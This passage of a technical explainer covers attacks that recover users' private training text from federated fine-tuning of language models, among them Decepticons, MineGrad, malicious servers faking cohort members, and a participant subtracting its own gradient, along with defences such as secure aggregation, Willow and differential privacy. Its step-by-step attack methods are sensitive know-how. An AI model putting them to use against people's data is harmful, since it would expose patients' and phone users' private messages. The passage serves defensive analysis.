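The next step uses the linear layers that every transformer block contains. Row i of such a layer takes a token's vector x and computes yᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights Wᵢ is (∂L/∂yᵢ) x, and the gradient for the bias bᵢ is ∂L/∂yᵢ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly.

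With many tokens this normally fails, because the layer processes each of them and their gradients add up. The division then gives a blend of all the vectors. The 2021 paper solved this by giving every row the same weights, m, but a different threshold. The ReLU function after the layer outputs zero for negative inputs, so a token contributes to a row's gradient only if m · x is above that row's threshold. If two rows have neighbouring thresholds, the difference between their gradients contains contributions only from tokens whose m · x falls between those thresholds.

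The DAGER example used the embeddings "the" = (1, 1, 0), "cat" = (1, 0, 1) and "sat" = (0, 1, 1). If m = (1, 2, 4), then m · x is 3 for "the", 5 for "cat" and 6 for "sat". Suppose ∂L/∂y is 1, 2 and 3 for the three tokens, and the attacker has arranged the rest of the model so that these values are the same in every row.

| Threshold | Tokens above it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
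| 2 | the, cat, sat | (3, 4, 5) | 6 |
| 4 | cat, sat | (2, 3, 5) | 5 |
| 5.5 | sat | (0, 3, 3) | 3 |

Subtracting the middle row from the top row leaves (1, 1, 0) and 1, which is "the". Subtracting the bottom row from the middle row leaves (2, 0, 2) and 2, and dividing (2, 0, 2) by 2 gives "cat". The bottom row gives "sat" directly.

In the real attack, the attacker spreads the thresholds over all the blocks and uses public text to estimate where m · x usually falls. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 of these layers with 3,072 rows each, or about 36,900 thresholds. If each of 6,000 tokens were equally likely to fall in any interval, about 85% would have an interval to themselves, and the rest would be blended with another token. So accuracy declines gradually as the text gets longer, instead of collapsing as DAGER's does.

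Each recovered vector still combines a word with its position. The attacker knows the model's position vectors, finds the one that fits best, subtracts it, and matches what remains to the word list.

### Sorting the words into texts

If an update covers five texts, the attacker now has five first tokens, five second tokens and so on, but doesn't know which came from the same text. To find out, Fowl and colleagues alter the model's attention, the only part in which tokens from the same text interact. They make every token attend almost entirely to the first token of its text and copy a piece of that token's vector into its own. All vectors from one text then contain the same piece, which the attacker uses to group them.

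The mark depends only on the first word, so two messages that begin with "I" would presumably get the same mark. This may matter more for text messages than for the Wikipedia articles in the experiments.

### How much text Decepticons recovers

Fowl and colleagues treated each Wikipedia article as a separate user. They attacked a three-layer transformer with 11 million parameters, BERT with 110 million and GPT-2 with 124 million. They counted a token as correct only if it was the right word in the right position, which is stricter than ROUGE-1.

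On GPT-2, the attack got more than 90% of tokens right, even in single texts of over 1,000 tokens. The accuracy of TAG, an older attack tested for comparison on the small transformer, dropped below 20% almost immediately. The paper also includes a reconstruction of a Wikipedia article of about 6,000 tokens, divided into several texts. The reconstruction was 84% correct and mostly readable, though many names were garbled.

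The attack also worked on updates averaged over several users. With more than 100 users and 32 tokens from each, it recovered almost all the words and put more than half of them in the right position. Averaging hides which user wrote a text, unless the text identifies the user.

Fowl and colleagues argue that the attack could work on real systems. They cite a version of the training for Gboard, Google's keyboard, in which each user contributed on average 400 sentences of four words. This kind of attack can handle 1,600 words per user, but that doesn't show it would have worked on Gboard. The keyboard model was a recurrent network, an older design without the attention layers that Decepticons uses to sort sentences, and many of the 400 short sentences would also start with the same word.

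All these results come from updates with a single training step. Several steps would shift the thresholds and blur the differences between rows. But the server usually sets the learning rate. If it chooses a tiny one, the model hardly changes between steps, so the total is close to a single gradient. *Decepticons* mentions this trick without testing it, and *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), which describes another attack by a malicious server, also suggests it. A device could refuse an implausibly low learning rate.

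### What MineGrad adds

The threshold method doesn't work on LoRA. It needs the gradient of a linear layer followed by ReLU or a similar function, but LoRA freezes the original layers, and no such function follows the small matrices it adds. Earlier attacks with altered models targeted full fine-tuning (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) and adapters, which are small trainable modules that do contain such a function (the MineGrad group, 2025). DAGER works on LoRA, but only if the batch has fewer tokens than the rank r.

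MineGrad reads the text from the gradient of LoRA's matrix B, which has r columns. The gradient of column n is a weighted sum of the token vectors:

gₙ = Σᵢ αₙᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the vector of the token at position i. Normally many tokens contribute to every column, but MineGrad alters the model so that one token's weight in each column is much larger than the others. It gives each position unusually large values in its own pair of vector entries, and makes a token's weight in a column depend on the product of two entries. Only the token at the position chosen for that column has large values in both, so the column gₙ is almost a multiple of that token's vector. The attacker rescales gₙ, subtracts the position vector and looks up the word.

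One layer can reveal r tokens this way. The altered model passes the vectors on almost unchanged, so the next layer can reveal the next r tokens. With r = 2 and the text "the cat sat down", one layer would reveal "the" and "cat", and the next would reveal "sat" and "down".

The number of tokens the attack can recover is still limited. RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT and the main model in the experiments, has 12 layers, and the attack needs the last one to combine the tokens. With r = 4, the attacker can recover 44 tokens from the other 11 layers, or 88 by using two LoRA matrices in each layer. That is enough for a short message but only part of a long clinical note.

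### MineGrad's results

Sami and colleagues tested the attack on models that classified short news items, reviews, encyclopedia entries and questions. With 16-token texts and rank r = 4, the average ROUGE-L score was 1.0 on three of the four BERT and RoBERTa models and between 0.91 and 0.94 on BERT-large. On GPT-2, the attack recovered over 99% of the tokens. DAGER did much worse when the rank was below 16. Lowering the rank didn't help the defender much, because several layers with r = 2 revealed as much as one layer with r = 16.

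Longer texts were harder to recover. On texts of 32 tokens, the attack recovered about 80% of the 16 tokens it targeted, and more when the attacker also replaced the word embeddings.

When a batch contains several texts, MineGrad recovers the average of the words at each position and searches the vocabulary for words that could have produced it. It found at least 97.8% of the tokens in batches of eight and between 42% and 52% in batches of 64. These percentages may overstate the damage, because Sami and colleagues describe no step like the one in Decepticons that sorts the words back into separate texts. Without that step, an attacker could know the first and second words of all eight texts in a batch but not which first word goes with which second word.

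### Does LoRA protect privacy by sharing less?

A LoRA update contains fewer numbers than a full update, but it is still much larger than a short text. In RoBERTa-base with r = 4, the gradient of a single matrix B contains 3,072 numbers, while a 16-token text is 16 choices from the vocabulary. An unaltered model mixes information about the text together in those numbers, but MineGrad shows that the server can prevent this by altering the model.

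Some added modules can reveal training text even when the server doesn't alter the model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* reports ROUGE scores above 99 when reconstructing batches of up to 128 texts with an honest-but-curious server. The attack targets adapters, including one placed directly after the embeddings, and doesn't carry over directly to LoRA.

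LoRA at low rank seems to help against an honest-but-curious server, judging by DAGER's rank limit and FedSpy-LLM's lower scores. It offers much less protection if the server also supplies the pretrained model, which MineGrad needs to alter along with the LoRA matrices. Hospitals that fine-tune a public model could therefore download it from its publisher and compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the published one. Any change to the frozen weights would change the fingerprint. This check doesn't work if the server's owner trained the model privately and there is no independent copy for comparison.

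### Would anyone notice?

Both altered models are bad at their jobs. Decepticons starts from random parameters and disables most of the attention, and MineGrad makes the model put almost every text in the same category. (If a text really belongs to that category, its gradient is zero and the attacker has to try another category in a later round.)

A phone's owner is unlikely to see any of this, because training runs in the background, and the server will already have the text by the time anyone investigates. Sami and colleagues also suggest attacking in an early round, when even an unaltered model is inaccurate.

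Software on the device could do better, since training computes the loss anyway. A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 per token, far above that of a trained language model. An app could skip training if the loss is much higher than in previous rounds. Neither paper tests this check. It would probably catch Decepticons after the first few rounds, but a more careful attacker could keep the model working, as Feng and Tramèr did in their attack on full fine-tuning.

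### Checking the model before training

A device could also check the parameters for repeated weights. Fowl and colleagues concede that this would expose Decepticons in its current form, but they expect attackers to adapt, for instance by adding a little noise to those weights.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, are more optimistic, arguing that attacks of this kind can't be both very effective and well hidden. Standard software for loading a model rejects or ignores layers that don't belong to it, which should stop attacks that add a layer, like the one from 2021. For attacks that change only parameters, they propose that the device run five trial training steps on 128 local examples and check the most vulnerable layers for abnormal changes. Their measure of abnormality reached almost 100 billion on an attacked image model, compared with less than 4,000 on an unaltered one. The check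 took less than a second, but on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They report no measurements on language models.

Research on images gives some support to both sides. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) showed that devices could detect the main earlier attacks by malicious servers. They then built an attack that is much harder to detect, in which the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. It recovered images from batches of up to 512. Wang and Li reply that this attack depends on batch normalisation, a technique that transformers generally don't use, and that further training on the device would undo the server's changes. So it's unclear whether anyone could hide an attack on text equally well.

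The known attacks on text are crude enough that a basic inspection should find them. The more immediate problem is that devices may not inspect anything. *LOKI* (2023), which presents another attack on images, notes that devices typically just follow the protocol they receive. The company that runs the server often writes the app too, so a check in the app would help against the company only if outsiders could verify what the app does. The check would still help against an intruder who can replace the parameters but not the app.

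### Noise, pruning and clipping

Some defences against gradient inversion don't consider altered models. *AEGIS* (2026), which hides parts of the gradient during fine-tuning, assumes an honest-but-curious server that doesn't adapt to the defence.

Fowl and colleagues discuss several defences against Decepticons, but they measured only the effect of dropout. It lowered the attack's accuracy on a 512-token text from 93% to 81%, but they note that a server can often switch dropout off. In their 2021 work on images, private details remained visible after they added noise with a scale of 0.01 to the gradient.

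Sami and colleagues found that MineGrad still recovered text with high accuracy when they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand times the strongest noise in the TIGER experiments. Pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero, had no effect on the attack even when it removed 99% of the entries, because the altered model concentrates the text in a few large ones. Clipping the gradients to 1 stopped the attack.

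These results make sense if the altered model produces gradients so large that the noise hardly matters, and clipping removes this advantage. But clipping alone may protect less than the test suggests. If it only shrinks the whole update by one factor, an attacker who knows the position vectors could probably work out the factor and undo the shrinking.

If a device clips its update and adds enough noise before sending it, the update has a differential privacy guarantee that holds whatever model the server sent. Fowl and colleagues consider this local form of differential privacy the most promising defence, and *Cutting Through Privacy* calls it the only robust one its authors know of. But every device has to add enough noise to hide its own text, and the combined noise can make the trained model much worse.

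## Hiding each update in a sum: secure aggregation

Most of the attacks described so far start from a single device's update, but the server needs only the weighted sum of the cohort's updates for federated averaging. Secure aggregation gives the server that sum while hiding the individual updates. Most later work builds on a protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). They designed it at Google for phones, which often lose their connection and can exchange messages only through the server.

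### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and the server should learn only the total, 13. The phones calculate modulo 20, so numbers wrap around after 19, like hours on a clock. For example, 30 becomes 10, and −21 becomes 19.

Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 19. Say A and B agree on 9, A and C on 17, and B and C on 6. In each pair, the phone whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it.

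| Phone | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 9 + 17 | 10 |
| B | 7 | − 9 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | − 17 − 6 | 19 |

The messages add up to 33, which is 13 modulo 20. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

The server can work out only the total. The phones would have sent the same three messages if they had held 13, 0 and 0 and the masks had been 5, 12 and 9. For every set of values that adds up to 13, some choice of masks would produce these messages. The wrap-around is essential because without it an unusually large message would suggest a large value.

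A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. Sending all these masks between phones would take too much data. Instead, each pair of phones agrees on a short seed through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, and both expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers to use as masks. In the exchange, each phone publishes one key and keeps another private, then combines its private key with the other phone's public key. Both get the same seed, but the server, which passes the public keys along, can't compute it.

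### When a phone drops out

Suppose C loses its connection before sending its message. The server has 10 and 4, which add up to 14, but A and B's values add up to 11. The extra 3 comes from the masks they shared with C (17 + 6 = 23, or 3 modulo 20). The server could ask A and B for those masks, but one of them might drop out before answering, which would leave more masks to recover.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every phone split its private key among the others beforehand, using a method called Shamir secret sharing. Any t of the pieces are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, a straight line will do. If C's key is 5, C draws a line that starts at height 5 and has a random slope, say 3. It gives A the height at position 1, which is 8, and B the height at position 2, which is 11. Together they can draw the line and read off the 5. A alone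 has one point, and a line through that point could start at any height. (The real scheme uses modular arithmetic here too, and curves instead of lines when t is larger.)

But C may only have been slow. The server treats C as having dropped out, rebuilds C's key and computes C's masks. Then C's message, 19, arrives. The server adds back the 23 that C subtracted and gets 42, which reveals that C holds 2. A malicious server could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out.

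To prevent this, each phone adds a second, private mask and splits the seed for that mask among the other phones. If C's private mask is 8, it sends 7 instead of 19. In the last step, the server can request either the pieces of a phone's key, if the phone dropped out, or the pieces of its private mask's seed, if its message arrived. Honest phones never hand over both for the same phone. If the server declares C missing and the 7 arrives later, removing the shared masks leaves 10, which is 2 plus a private mask the server can't recover.

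This works only if the server tells every phone the same thing about who dropped out, an assumption that *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) spells out. A malicious server could tell half the phones that C had dropped out and the other half that it was still there, and collect both sets of pieces. In the version of the protocol for malicious servers, the phones sign the list of survivors and release their pieces only once they have seen t signatures on the same list. If t is more than half the cohort and each phone signs only one list, two different lists can't both have t signatures. If the server may also be working with up to a third of the phones, t has to be more than two thirds of the cohort.

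### Four rounds and what they cost

Each phone has to stay in contact for four rounds:

1. It publishes its keys.
2. It sends out the encrypted pieces of its secrets.
3. It sends its masked update.
4. It hands over the pieces the server needs to remove the remaining masks.

The signatures add a fifth round, before the last one.

Secure aggregation adds a modest amount to the data each phone transfers. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much as it would without protection. With 16,384 phones and 17 million numbers, the factor is 1.98. Most of the increase comes from the modulus, which has to be larger than any possible total. The sum of 16-bit numbers from 1,024 phones can take up 26 bits, so every phone has to send 26 bits per number, 1.63 times as many as without protection. The keys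 and pieces account for the rest.

The bigger problem was the server's computing time. These are the times Bonawitz and colleagues measured in a simulation on a workstation, with only 100,000 numbers per update:

| Phones | Each phone | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 5 s | 181 s | 414 s |

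For every missing phone, the server has to regenerate a full-length mask for each phone that remains, so at a given dropout rate its work grows with the square of the number of phones. Google's keyboard training is much larger than this test. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed for 6,500 phones per round, and their smallest models had 2.4 million parameters. By the same scaling, one round at that size with 10% dropouts would take the workstation about 50 hours. A company can spread the work over many processors, but the amount of computation was still a reason to look for a more efficient protocol.

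Bonawitz and colleagues had suggested that each phone might exchange masks with only some of the others. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a protocol in which each phone's computation and communication barely increase as more phones take part.

Even so, Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for only two of the more than twenty Gboard models they trained, which predicted the next word in US English and in European Spanish. Training was "notably slower" with it. For the other models, the secrecy of individual updates depended on Google's access rules.

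Masking requires whole numbers, but model updates consist of fractions, so each phone training the two models had to convert its update. It clipped the update, multiplied it by a large constant, mixed the entries so that no single one stood out, and rounded each randomly up or down. The server reversed the mixing and scaling after adding up the updates.

### One message per phone: Willow

Phones often fail to complete a protocol that requires four responses over several minutes. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, give this as the reason Google's first two generations of secure aggregation were not adopted more widely. Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues presented at CRYPTO 2025, requires only one message from an ordinary phone.

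Willow replaces the pairwise masks with a mask that each phone makes alone, from a one-time key. The public rule for making it preserves addition, so that the masks of several phones add up to the mask of their combined key. "Multiply the key by 3, modulo 20" is such a rule. If A, B and C pick the keys 5, 9 and 4, their masks are 15, 7 and 12:

| Phone | Value | Key | Mask | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
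| A | 4 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Sum (modulo 20) | 13 | 18 | 14 | 7 |

The server can add up the last column. To get from 7 to 13, it needs only the combined key, 18, because the rule turns 18 into the combined mask, 14. Each phone therefore also sends its key, encrypted in a way that lets the server add the keys without decrypting them. A small committee shares the ability to decrypt, and it decrypts only the sum, 18, not the individual keys 5, 9 and 4. In the real protocol, a short key produces a mask for a long list of numbers, and small random errors make it infeasible to work backwards from the mask to the key.

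A phone can now go offline as soon as it has sent its message, because its mask doesn't depend on any other phone's. If it goes offline earlier, the total doesn't include its update.

The committee is a new point of attack. If enough of its members cooperate with the server, they can decrypt one person's key. Even honest members need to know that they are decrypting the sum of many keys, because a malicious server could send them one person's key alone. Willow therefore has a committee check the server's addition, which takes more work as more phones take part. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces this check with a compact proof. For 8 million phones, the proof is under 60 kilobytes, and the committee can verify it in under a second.

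They also closed a gap in Willow's security proof. Phones prove that their messages are well formed without revealing the contents, but the type of proof Willow required was too weak to rule out messages that an attacker derives from someone else's. An attacker who could submit altered copies of Anna's message might, for instance, make her value count many times and stand out in the total.

*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) describes another one-message protocol. TACITA (IACR, 2025) is a third, and according to its abstract, Willow and OPA don't stop the server from manipulating the encrypted inputs. Because such disagreements are still open, the security claims for one-message protocols seem less settled than those for the 2017 design.

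### Google's 2026 system counts things and doesn't train models

On 27 May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a Google system that runs a one-message protocol inside a TEE, the sealed server hardware. They don't use the name Willow, but the design they describe closely matches it, and they thank Bell-Clark among the contributors. Phones take turns serving on the small committees.

Each layer makes up for a weakness in the other. Researchers regularly find new ways to extract data from TEEs, but an attacker who broke into the hardware here would find only encrypted contributions until the last step, after the system has added them up. The hardware lets outsiders verify that the server is running the protocol's published code.

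The system's first use is analytics for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps warn people about unwanted content. Google wants to know, for example, how often SafetyCore's warnings are correct across many phones, without seeing the content that triggered them. This use involves counting, not training a language model. The announcement gives no measurements of the system's speed or scale.

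Training would involve far more data. According to Hafezi and colleagues, a contribution in Willow takes up about 1.5 kilobytes on the server. An update for the smallest of the Gboard models would take up at least 4.8 megabytes at 16 bits per number, more than 3,000 times as much. A one-message protocol may well handle that, but the SafetyCore deployment isn't evidence that it can.

### What a sum still reveals

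All these protocols hide who contributed what, but not the total, as Bonawitz and colleagues note about their own protocol. From the combined update, the server may still learn that someone in the cohort typed a certain word, but not who. A server that alters the model, as in Decepticons, can also recover much of the text.

A rough calculation suggests that a thousand other people's updates would not hide Anna's. Suppose the server tries to determine whether Anna's phone trained on a particular message, which is known as membership inference, and already has the rest of her text. It can then compute her update with and without the message and check which version fits the sum better.

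Let an update have p entries, all independent and of typical size s. Its length is then about s√p. If the message changes the update by a fraction f of that length, it shifts the sum by f · s√p in one known direction. The other n − 1 updates blur the sum in that direction by only about s√(n − 1), because most of their length points elsewhere. The ratio of the shift to the blur is

f · √(p / (n − 1))

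With 2.4 million parameters, 1,000 phones and a message that changes Anna's update by a tenth, the ratio is 4.9, and the server would guess correctly more than 99% of the time. A sum over the same number of phones hides each update less well when the model has more parameters. An actual attack would be harder, because real updates resemble each other more than this calculation assumes and few attackers know nearly all of someone's text.

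Random noise protects much better because it is deliberately large in every direction. In the Gboard training, Xu and colleagues set the noise at seven times the clipping limit. No update can be longer than that limit, so changing one by a tenth shifts the sum by at most a tenth of the limit, which is far smaller than the noise. The server learns practically nothing about the message from one round.

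### Sharing the noise among the phones

In Xu and colleagues' system, the server adds the noise after computing the sum, so it sees the exact total. Local differential privacy, in which each phone adds the full amount of noise itself, avoids this but makes the total very noisy.

Distributed differential privacy combines the advantages of both. Each phone adds a small part of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total. The variances of independent noise add up, so if the sum needs noise with standard deviation σ, each of m phones adds noise with standard deviation σ/√m. The table compares the three arrangements for Gboard's figures of 6,500 phones and σ = 7, both measured in clipping limits:

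| Who adds the noise | Noise on each update | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| The server | 0 | 7 |
| Every phone, in full | 7 | 564 |
| Every phone, a share | 0.087 | 7 |

The method depends on secure aggregation, since noise of 0.087 alone hardly hides an update. It also needs enough phones to finish, because if a third of them drop out, a third of the noise variance is lost. Setting each phone's noise for the smallest cohort the protocol would accept solves this. If that cohort is two thirds of the phones, each phone has to add about 22% more noise, and the total is somewhat noisier than necessary when every phone finishes. The noise must also be in whole numbers to fit the modular arithmetic. Xu and colleagues point to two 2021 methods for this but did not use them on Gboard, where they treated the server as honest but curious.

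### Filling the cohort with fake phones

A malicious server can isolate Anna's update from the sum without breaking any cryptography, by inviting her phone to a round and simulating all the other participants. If B and C are programs on the server that both enter 0, the total of the three is A's value. The same trick undermines distributed noise, because the fake phones won't add any. With 6,499 fakes in the cohort, only Anna's own share of the noise, 0.087, protects her, which gives an ε of more than 60 for that one round.

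Bonawitz and colleagues counter this attack with a registry of identities. Each phone registers a signing key with a trusted third party, and the other phones accept only messages with valid signatures, so the server can no longer invent participants. Alternatively, one can assume that the server is honest for just one step, when it passes along the phones' first keys.

The registry solves the problem in principle, but whoever runs it must be able to tell a real phone from a program and must be independent of the server's operator. On Android, the obvious candidate for identifying real phones is Google, which also runs the server for Gboard. The problem is easier for hospitals, because a dozen institutions can exchange keys in person. Planning the noise for a cohort that is only one-third honest would also help, but each phone would have to add 1.7 times as much noise, and there would still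 have to be some way to limit the fakes to two thirds of the cohort.

### Sending each phone a different model

Pasquini and colleagues (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can also recover one person's exact update from the total without changing the cohort. The server sends different models to different people, and the attack works however many people take part.

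The server might send Anna the normal model and everyone else a model with one layer switched off, so that their gradients for that layer are zero. If the cohort's true values were 4, 7 and 2, the phones would send masked values of 4, 0 and 0, and the server would receive their sum, which is Anna's 4. The cryptography works as designed and all the phones are real, so a registry of identities doesn't help.

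The usual countermeasure is for phones to check that they all received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. With pairwise masks, this needn't take an extra round. Phones could mix a fingerprint of the model into the seeds for their masks. If two phones had different models, their masks wouldn't cancel, and the server would end up with random numbers. This seems to take little extra work to prevent a serious attack. The server could still send the same malicious model to everyone, so phones would also need the checks on the model itself described in the previous section.

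Secure aggregation also hides the updates of malicious phones. If C enters 5 instead of 2, the server gets 16 and can't tell which phone inflated its value. In 2017, proving that a single hidden value was within bounds would have required more resources than the whole protocol, though researchers have since found more efficient proofs.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Participants encrypt their updates, the server adds them up without being able to read them, and the participants decrypt the result. This hides even the total from the server, whereas secure aggregation reveals it. Willow already uses the same idea for its keys.

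Encrypting large updates is slow and produces a lot of data. In *SHE-LoRA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both for LoRA updates of a model with 3 billion parameters. Encrypting a tenth of the update with their method took 262 seconds over five rounds and produced 1.9 gigabytes of encrypted data. An older method, MaskCrypt, took more than four hours and produced 5.3 gigabytes. The researchers therefore propose encrypting only the most sensitive columns of LoRA's matrix A (0.125% to 0.5% of the columns for this model) and sending the rest unencrypted.

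They report that this is enough to stop DAGER. At LoRA rank 256, encrypting a single column lowered DAGER's ROUGE-1 score from 90 to 66 on batches of four short texts, and from 81 to 0 on batches of eight. But a zero from DAGER is weak evidence, because its strict threshold also led it to score zero against tiny amounts of noise that didn't stop TIGER. Encrypting one column leaves almost all of the information in place, so an attacker who worked out which column it was could drop the same entry from every word's embedding and run the test on the rest.

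All participants in SHE-LoRA also share one decryption key. If any of them passes it to the server, the server can read everyone's encrypted columns. Liu and colleagues assume this won't happen. That may be reasonable for a few hospitals bound by contract, but hardly for the phones and other small devices the method is meant for. (Their experiment simulated 50 participants on one server.) They suggest splitting the key among several parties as future work, which would bring the design closer to Willow's committee. Whoever holds the key, the participants still have to receive the combined update to continue training.

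## One participant reading the others' text from the combined update

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, but the server still has to send out the new model. Anyone who has both the old and the new model can work out the combined update. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious participant can use this combined update to recover other participants' sentences word for word. The attacks described so far needed either a single device's update or a malicious server.

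### From two models to everyone else's gradient

Suppose c participants, one of them the attacker, each compute a gradient on their own text. The server averages the gradients and takes one training step with learning rate η. The attacker has the model from before the round, w(t), and the new one, w(t+1), which is enough to calculate the average gradient:

G = (w(t) − w(t+1)) / η

The attacker also knows their own gradient, g, and can take it out:

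R = (cG − g) / (c − 1)

R is the average gradient of the other participants. For example, suppose three hospitals, one of them the attacker, train with a learning rate of η = 0.1, and one parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.48. The average gradient for that parameter was 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, so the three gradients add up to 0.6. If the attacker's own gradient was 0.4, the other two add up to 0.2, so R is 0.1.

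Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides only the individual updates, not their total. If phones A, B and C hold 4, 7 and 2, the protocol reveals the total of 13. A's owner can subtract A's 4 and learn that B and C hold 9 between them. Hiding the total from A would mean withholding the new model, which A needs for the next round. Homomorphic encryption doesn't prevent this either, because the participants decrypt the total themselves.

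The fewer other participants there are, the less well the combined update hides them. In a federation of two, R is the other participant's gradient. If three of four hospitals pool what they know, they can recover the fourth's gradient exactly. Peer-to-peer training, which has no central server, gives colluding participants more information because each receives a different sum. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, separated such sums into individual updates despite secure aggregation.

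*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already used this subtraction to test whether a particular review of a health-care provider was in another participant's training batch. The attacker answered yes if the batch's word list contained every word of the review. With two participants in the federation, 92% of the yes answers were right when the batch held 32 reviews, and 62% when it held 512. This test requires the attacker to have the review already, and recovering unknown text is harder.

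### Proposing sentences and checking them

Shrikanth and colleagues' attack first recovers the list of words in the text. On models with separate embedding matrices, it gets this list from the non-zero rows of the input-embedding gradient. It then builds sentences from those words, guided by the output-embedding gradient.

In the earlier example, "the cat sat", the output row for "sat" was 0.2h₁ − 0.8h₂, where h₂ is the vector the model computes after reading "the cat". With the signs reversed, this row points mostly along h₂. The attacker can run the model on "the cat" to get h₂, then compare its direction with every reversed row. If h₁ and h₂ are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) is 0.97 for "sat", −0.24 for "cat" and −0.71 for "dog", so "sat" probably came next.

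When the update covers many sentences, each row mixes many such vectors. The attack therefore removes the directions that most rows share and gives a small bonus to continuations to which the language model assigns high probability. It uses beam search, keeping the four best partial sentences for each possible first word and extending them one word at a time.

Most of the resulting candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one against R. They compute the gradient that training on the candidate alone would produce and compare it with R word by word. Suppose only one sentence in the whole update contains "warfarin". Then the word's row in R, call it r, must be a multiple of the row the correct candidate produces, call it a. The best-fitting multiple is

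β = (a · r) / ‖a‖²

If a = (2, 4) and r = (0.02, 0.04), then β = 0.01 fits exactly. If another participant also used the word, r might be (0.05, 0.01). The best β is then 0.007, which gives βa = (0.014, 0.028), far from r.

The attack accepts a candidate if at least three of its words pass this test with nearly the same β. One of them must be close to the end, which rules out sentences that break off too early. For further evidence, the attack uses the same β to compare a second set of gradients, from after the model's first block.

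### Why subtraction helps

The word test works best for words that occur in only one sentence. Suppose the update covers "Anna takes warfarin every day for her heart" and "Tom takes aspirin every day now". The attacker can't test the last word of either sentence, because the model only predicts it and never uses it as input. In the first sentence, "Anna", "warfarin", "for" and "her" occur nowhere else, so the attacker can confirm the sentence. The attacker can't confirm the second, because that takes three such words and it has only "Tom" and "aspirin".

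But the attacker now knows the first sentence and its β, so they can calculate its contribution to R and subtract it. The rows for "takes", "every" and "day" then contain only what came from Tom's sentence, and five of its words pass the test. The subtraction also removes the first sentence's contribution from the output rows, which makes it easier to propose the right sentences in the next pass. The attacker repeats all the steps until a pass confirms nothing new.

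In the main test, four participants each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass confirmed 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven later passes each found new ones, bringing the total to 100, all of them correct. The attack recovered no sentences without the comparison with the output rows, and 48 without the bonus for likely continuations.

This update contained up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension of 768, which is too many for DAGER's word test to work. The new attack has a looser limit because its second set of gradients comes from the model's first feed-forward layer, which is usually four times as wide as the hidden dimension, and because only distinct tokens count towards the limit. The 2,048 tokens included 921 distinct ones. The attack can still fail below this limit, because a token that occurs in many sentences blurs their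 gradients together.

### How much text the attack recovers

Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, with hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The texts were film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical articles from PubMed. These are the numbers of sentences recovered exactly on Pythia-160M:

| Text | 128 sentences (2,048 tokens) | 512 sentences (8,192 tokens) |
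|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 42 |
| Emails | 123 | 48 |
| Medical articles | 117 | 76 |

The recovered emails included a street address, phone numbers and a visit to a named doctor. With four times as much text, the attack recovered fewer sentences in total as well as a smaller share, and recovery approached zero when the combined update covered still more text. Recovery was similar whether the extra text came from more participants (43.2% with 512 sentences of eight tokens) or from more sentences per participant (40.8% with the same amount of text).

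The paper reports that the attack recovers up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The 80.2% is probably the rate at the fourfold ratio, since the email result in the table is higher, at 96% (123 of 128). The only listed test size with exactly that ratio is GPT-J with 16 participants, each with 64 sentences of 16 tokens, for a total of 16,384 tokens.

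Shrikanth and colleagues also claim 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts really was in the training text. This is true of their main tests, which used short sentences. In a test with longer emails, with four participants and eight emails each, the attack still recovered everything at up to 48 tokens. But precision was 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96, so an attacker who recovers long passages can't be sure which of them are real. The total amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because eight 64-token emails from each of four participants come to 2,048 tokens, the same as in the film-review test with perfect precision.

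The attack takes little compute on small models. On one data-centre graphics processor, attacking either of the two Pythia models took about a minute or less for 32 sentences of eight tokens, and 11 to 19 minutes for 64 sentences of 16 tokens. Each of these runs recovered at least 84% of the sentences exactly.

### Why the older attacks scored zero

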